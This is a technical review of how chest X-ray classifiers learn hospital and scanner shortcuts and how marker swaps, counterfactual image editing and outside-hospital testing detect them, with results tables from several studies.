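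Vision transformers also commonly attend heavily to the edge of an image. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes patches, often in the background near the border, that receive a lot of attention but contain little information. This probably doesn't fully explain the attention head in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's work, because its attention varied with the contents of the corner, whereas these patches behave much the same from image to image. Still, attention to a corner is weak evidence of a shortcut.

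The broader distinction is between encoding a cue and relying on it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives formal definitions. A network's internal values encode a cue M if they contain information about it, and M is decodable if a chosen kind of simple model can predict it from those values accurately enough. A classifier f uses M only if changing M changes its output, so there is no use when

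P(f(X) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(X) | do(M = m₂)) for all m₁ and m₂

Here "do" means setting the cue while leaving its other causes alone, rather than selecting images that already have it. A swap test approximates this by giving an image another hospital's marker. A network could store the state of the lungs in one set of internal values and the hospital's marker in another, then base its diagnosis only on the first set. The marker could then be decoded perfectly from the network's internal values but would have no effect on the diagnosis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore advises researchers to change or remove the information and check whether later computations change as expected.

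Chest radiograph networks can encode a patient characteristic without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, noted that it was unclear how to establish whether a network uses the patient characteristics it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect ten findings from the internal values that six networks computed for MIMIC-CXR images. They then subtracted the part of those values that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic, retrained the classifiers and measured the fall in AUC.

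| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these characteristics to predict but mattered least. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding was a better guide to how far the AUC fell, explaining about half of the variation. If markers behave similarly, a tester should prioritize those that strongly predict disease, even if the network represents other markers more strongly.

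The method removes only linear traces, and a small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining values with an AUC of 0.97. It also retrains the classifier, so it measures how much the findings depend on that information in general, whereas a marker test measures how one finished classifier responds. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead checks whether differences in fairness rise and fall with how strongly networks encode a characteristic. For markers, a developer could train networks that encode a hospital token more or less strongly and check whether the shift in a swap test grows with the strength of the encoding.

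### The experiment that would decide

Research on text in other images offers an example to follow. Besides using linear probes, *Dyslexify* added misleading text to photographs of skin lesions, which lowered a diagnostic model's accuracy by up to 22.1 points. Disabling selected attention heads recovered up to 19.3 points. Liu and colleagues used a gentler method that turns attention in text-reading heads away from the image patches, and improved accuracy on everyday images with misleading text by up to 46.9%. Both studies showed that the text changed predictions before the researchers altered any heads. But the text named a class, so these results do not show that a hospital token would have the same effect.

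Muhumuza and Kalenzi could apply this design to their chest classifiers. They would insert and remove real markers, first with every head working and then with the three heads disabled, and measure the shift in log odds each time.

| Shift with all heads working | Shift with three heads disabled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The classifier makes little use of the marker |
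| Large | Near zero | The three heads carry most of the effect |
| Large | About as large | Other components can carry the effect |

The last result would support their redundancy explanation, but it would also mean that a marker test had detected the network's reliance on markers. A result near zero would favour the simpler explanation that the network attends to the text without using it for the diagnosis, but only if the markers came from several hospitals and the shift was small in both directions.

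To show that output tests can miss a classifier's use of text, the researchers would need a classifier that is known to use text and still passes. They could train one network on radiographs in which a marker predicts disease, and another on the same number of radiographs in which the marker is equally common with and without disease. If attention heads in both networks focus on the marker but only the first network's diagnoses shift, attention is a poor guide to reliance and the marker test is a good one. If the first network's diagnoses don't shift in either direction, yet its accuracy falls sharply on real images in which the marker contradicts the disease, the test has missed the network's reliance on the marker.

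Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose a similar comparison as their "definitive experiment". They would train one network on radiographs with consistent text and another on radiographs without any. This would show whether training on text affects what the heads attend to, but it would settle the dispute about output tests only if the researchers also measured how much the diagnoses changed.

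## What reliance lies outside the marker and escapes the test?

A marker test changes only the marker. If a classifier instead identifies the hospital from the grain of the image or the position of the patient, its scores stay the same when the tester inserts, removes or swaps markers. Suppose a classifier's log odds of pneumonia are L + 3s, where L depends on the lungs and s is 1 for images from hospital A's scanners and 0 for all others. Changing the marker has no effect on the score, but the classifier still multiplies the odds for A's patients by about 20. A fix that targets only markers could leave this reliance on the scanner in place.

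### Recognising a hospital without its marker

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify hospitals. Its last layers divide an image into a 7×7 grid, and the researchers calculated which hospital each square would indicate by itself. Across 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 squares per image each indicated NIH with a probability of at least 95%, with a range of 21 to 49. The corners contributed most, but a marker rarely covers more than a few squares.

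This doesn't quite prove that the other squares contain their own evidence. Each layer of such a network combines neighbouring areas, so its output for a square over the lungs also depends on pixels well outside that square, possibly including a marker. A stricter experiment removes the markers before training. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal radiographs from each of four public collections and trained networks to identify which collection an image came from. They gave every image the same average and spread of brightness, and used different patients for training and testing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

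| What the network received | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.28% |
| Heart and lungs only | 98.96% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.63% |

The lungs and heart alone are enough to identify the collection almost perfectly. Some of the evidence may come from how each collection stored its files, because two of them used a different image format before Dack and Dai converted everything to one. The outlines contain no texture, so with them the network must have used the shape and position of the organs, or quirks in how a segmentation program traced the organs.

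Zech and colleagues found that departments can be as easy to recognise as hospitals. They trained a network to tell portable radiographs from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those from its emergency department, and it classified all 5,805 inpatient and 449 emergency test images correctly. They learned why only by looking through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The Fujifilm images carried distinctive text, and the archive stored them with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Erasing the text would have left the inversion, which affects every pixel.

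This cue was perfectly readable but would have helped little in predicting pneumonia. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and about 93% of the images came from the wards. Ranking images by department alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.51, compared with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues got by ranking them by hospital.

Contrast and sharpness can also reveal the source. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) split 46,894 normal radiographs at random into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network for each alteration to tell the halves apart. Since neither half showed disease, the networks could learn only the alteration. They then ran both networks on COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a public dataset that many groups have used, the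 sharpness network separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network with an AUC of 0.81. On three datasets that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on new images from COVIDx but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other datasets. A classifier trained on images from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and period, scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the other datasets. Contrast and sharpness were available as shortcuts in COVIDx and may explain the first classifier's drop. But COVIDx probably contains other shortcuts too, and Zhang and colleagues did not alter the contrast of test images to see whether the COVID-19 scores changed.

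### Redrawing a radiograph as if another scanner had taken it

Testing for cues that run through the whole image requires changing the whole image. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to redraw PadChest radiographs as if another maker's scanner had taken them. The generator encodes a radiograph as a set of internal values and receives the scanner's name separately. The researchers then change the name and have the generator turn the same values back into an image. The values don't need to describe the scanner, so they should mostly describe the patient, and the new image should keep the anatomy and change only what depends on the scanner.

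The researchers trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, nine on each maker's images, using three architectures. They tested each classifier on new images from the maker it was trained on, on redrawn images, and on real images from the other maker. They chose the other maker's images so that pneumonia and each age group were as common as in the original test set. They used the redrawn images to predict the change in performance, then compared the prediction with the real change.

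Predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93. Among five simple edits tested for comparison, such as blurring the images or changing their brightness, the highest correlation was 0.30, from a change in sharpness.

Performance fell when classifiers moved to one maker's images and rose when they moved to the other's. The redrawn images predicted the right direction for every classifier, and that alone may account for much of the 0.93. A second measure, Kendall's tau, was 0.49. It is the share of classifier pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 contain one classifier from each group of nine. If performance fell throughout one group and rose throughout the other, a method that ranked those 81 pairs correctly and guessed the rest would have a tau of about 81/153, or 0.53. The redrawn images therefore seem to have predicted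 whether a change of scanner would help or harm, but not which of nine classifiers facing the same change would do worst, which a hospital choosing between them needs to know. The method did better when the researchers changed the patient's sex instead of the scanner, with a tau of 0.70, which is more than the split into two groups could produce.

The results were weaker for mammograms. The researchers trained nine classifiers of breast density on images from one scanner model and tested them on three others. The redrawn images predicted the right direction in 96% of cases, with a correlation of 0.69, but underestimated some of the drops. For one scanner model, their average error was 0.031 in AUC, hardly better than the 0.033 of the best simple edit. A developer who used them to decide whether a classifier was safe for that scanner would have been too optimistic.

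The method also needs images from the scanner it simulates. Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from every scanner in the experiment, but without diagnoses. A hospital therefore doesn't have to label images from a new machine, but the method can't help until someone has images from that machine.

Another limit is that the generator learns whatever distinguishes one scanner's images from another's, including differences between the patients. In the PadChest test images, the pneumonia rate was 6.1% for one scanner maker and 2.0% for the other. The generator might therefore add or remove faint signs of pneumonia along with the scanner's noise. Stammel and colleagues assume that the type of scanner is unrelated to other causes of an image's appearance, but acknowledge that such assumptions may not hold.

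Redrawing a PadChest image may also add or erase the "R" that one maker's images have in the corner. A drop in performance could then come from the marker, the noise or both. The tester could separate them by pasting the original corner back into the redrawn image and running the classifier again. Any shift that remains must come from the rest of the image.

### Erasing the disease and keeping the hospital

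A tester can also erase the disease and leave every trace of the hospital in place. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues did this with a COVID-19 classifier whose positive images came from a Spanish collection and negative images from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. The Spanish images came with boxes around the signs of COVID-19. An image generator replaced the contents of the boxes with healthy-looking lung and left everything outside them, including the markers, unchanged. The correct answer for all 2,774 edited images was negative.

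| Source of the training images | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, disease erased |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative from different collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Positive and negative from the same collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The first classifier still classified almost 95% of the edited images as positive. The second classifier serves as a control. If the generator had left signs of disease behind, or if its edits looked like disease, it should have made the same mistake, but its accuracy hardly changed.

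The generator's bias makes the result more convincing. In the supplement to *RadEdit*, Pérez-García and Bond-Taylor suggest that editing an unfamiliar image makes it look more like the generator's training images, which included MIMIC-CXR but not the Spanish collection. Any such bias would have made the edited images look more like the classifier's negative examples, yet the classifier still classified them as positive.

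The L + 3s classifier from the start of this section would pass a marker test but fail this one. This test does not show whether the cue was a marker, the contrast or the patient's position. Swapping the markers in the edited images and measuring how far the scores fall would show how much the markers contributed.

*RadEdit* also describes errors that arise when a generator can edit the whole image. When removing COVID-19, an earlier method also deleted the laterality marker and changed the field of view and the contrast. It deleted the chest drain along with a collapsed lung, because the generator had learned that the two occur together. Such edits can hide a shortcut from the tester. If the marker disappears with the disease, a classifier that relies on the marker will correctly lower its score and appear to rely on the lungs.

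Restricting the edit to a marked area prevents this but can leave a visible border. When another method added an opacity to a lung, a dark gap remained between the opacity and the heart. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore mark one area that the generator should edit and another that it must not touch, and let it adjust the rest so the parts fit together. They also use software to discard edits that don't match the instructions, but they note that it can't detect the artifacts described above. The method also assumes that the disease and the shortcut are in different places. But a radiograph flattens the body into two dimensions, so a tube can lie across the area that the tester wants to change.

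### Adding a disease to a normal radiograph

The generator in *RoentMod*, a 2025 preprint and 2026 journal article, makes the reverse edit, adding a finding to a normal radiograph. To check whether this changed the scores for other diseases, the researchers tested four existing classifiers on MIMIC-CXR originals and on copies with one of six added findings: an enlarged heart, edema, pleural effusion, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass.

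In all four classifiers, adding one finding also raised the scores for findings that the researchers had not added. In the classifier with the strongest effect, the scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. The researchers conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut to another. This is plausible because sick patients often have several findings, and a classifier trained on their images could learn to detect illness in general.

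The edits probably caused part of the rise. Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images and saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images meant to show something else, and in 92% of those meant to show edema. A higher score for an enlarged heart was correct in those images. The researchers discarded images with unintended findings only if those findings were outside the eight they studied, so the enlarged hearts remained. Unintended findings are a less likely reason for higher hernia scores after the generator added edema.

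Some changes may also be invisible to people reading the radiographs. *RoentMod* uses an existing generator called RoentGen. Using contrast alone, one of Zhang and colleagues' models could tell RoentGen's synthetic radiographs from real ones with an AUC equivalent to 0.95. The difference may be smaller in *RoentMod*, which starts from a real radiograph and redraws it only partly, and its researchers found no major change in the distribution of pixel brightness. Heatmaps for one classifier also support their interpretation, because they highlighted the added finding even when the score was for a different disease. But the researchers acknowledge that changes too subtle for readers to notice could affect the test.

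All six edited copies of each normal radiograph had an added disease, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the disease from the effect of redrawing the image. A control edit would help, as it does in a marker test. The researchers could pass each normal radiograph through the generator with an instruction to add nothing, then subtract the resulting shift from the shift measured after each disease edit.

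*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* gives an idea of how much redrawing an image can change a prediction. The experiment used three classifiers trained to detect enlarged hearts and a generator that added or removed pacemakers in the test images. The predicted probability changed by an average of 0.36 when every diseased training image and no healthy one had a pacemaker, and by 0.15 when the shares were 75% and 25%. It still changed by 0.12 when pacemakers were equally common in both groups, although that third classifier had no reason to use them. The third classifier's changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so they look more like noise from editing than a response to pacemakers. The 0.15 change is therefore not clear evidence of reliance on its own.

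*RoentMod* also reports an attempt to repair the problem by training a new classifier on 65,315 real NIH radiographs and 136,000 synthetic ones. Most of the unwanted rises disappeared when the test was repeated. But the same generator produced both the training and test edits, so this test has the same weakness as testing a repaired classifier on the markers it was trained with. The new classifier may have learned how to treat this generator's images without changing how it treats real ones.

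A side effect makes this worry more than theoretical. Each edited training image was meant to show exactly one disease, and the new classifier tended to score other diseases too low when one was present, which the article calls a slight "reverse" shortcut. If the classifier can recognise a synthetic image, it can learn to look for one disease and rule out the rest, and the test rewards this.

Results on real images are better evidence that the repair helped. On images from the hospital in Alicante, the new classifier had an AUC of 0.898 for hernia, compared with 0.784 for an existing classifier trained only on real NIH images. Its AUC was also higher for every other finding except lung masses, and on the Stanford images it was higher for all five findings that the researchers could test. However, they did not train the existing classifier themselves, and their generator had learned from Boston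 radiographs, so the new classifier benefited indirectly from a second hospital's data. Either difference could explain some of the improvement. A tester could find out whether the repair also removed the shortcut by repeating the experiment with edits from an unrelated generator.

### What each kind of test can detect

| Test | What changes | What a bad result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
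| Marker test | The marker | Reliance on that marker | Every other cue to the hospital |
| Redrawing for another scanner | Whatever the generator associates with the scanner | Performance depends on the scanner's appearance, possibly including its markers | Scanners without training images, and cues the generator fails to copy |
| Erasing the disease | The diseased area | Reliance on something outside that area | Which cue is responsible |
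| Adding a disease | One finding, plus side effects of the edit | A response to the wrong disease or to the edit | Cues to the hospital that the edit leaves alone |
| Outside hospital | Patients, scanners, markers and labels, all at once | Performance does not carry over to that hospital | The cause, and shortcuts that work at both hospitals |

A test on images from an outside hospital needs no editing, so it adds no editing artifacts, and it can expose a cue that nobody thought to edit. The classifier trained on COVIDx failed on all three outside datasets, whichever shortcuts it used. But the result can depend on which hospital the tester chooses. Zech and colleagues' network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 at Indiana. The drop at Mount Sinai was statistically significant and the one at Indiana was not, partly because Indiana had so few cases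 of pneumonia.

A drop in performance at a second hospital can also come from the labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a radiologist's report that found no sign of pneumonia, which the labelling software recorded as pneumonia. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from two of the public datasets disagreed with many of them. If two hospitals' labels contain different errors, a classifier can look worse at the second even if it reads the lungs equally well at both. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier can also look better at an outside hospital if that hospital has cleaner labels or more obvious cases.

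Testing on images from outside hospitals is least useful for detecting shortcuts that work almost everywhere, such as chest drains. In the dataset that Pérez-García and colleagues used, only 1% of images showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and their test set contained only 16 such images. They therefore erased the collapsed lung from more than 600 images and kept the drain. A classifier that was right for 93.3% of the ordinary test images was right for only 17.9% of the edited ones. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline the collapsed lung, fell from 93.7% to 81.7%. That smaller drop could come from remaining reliance on drains or from flaws in the edits.
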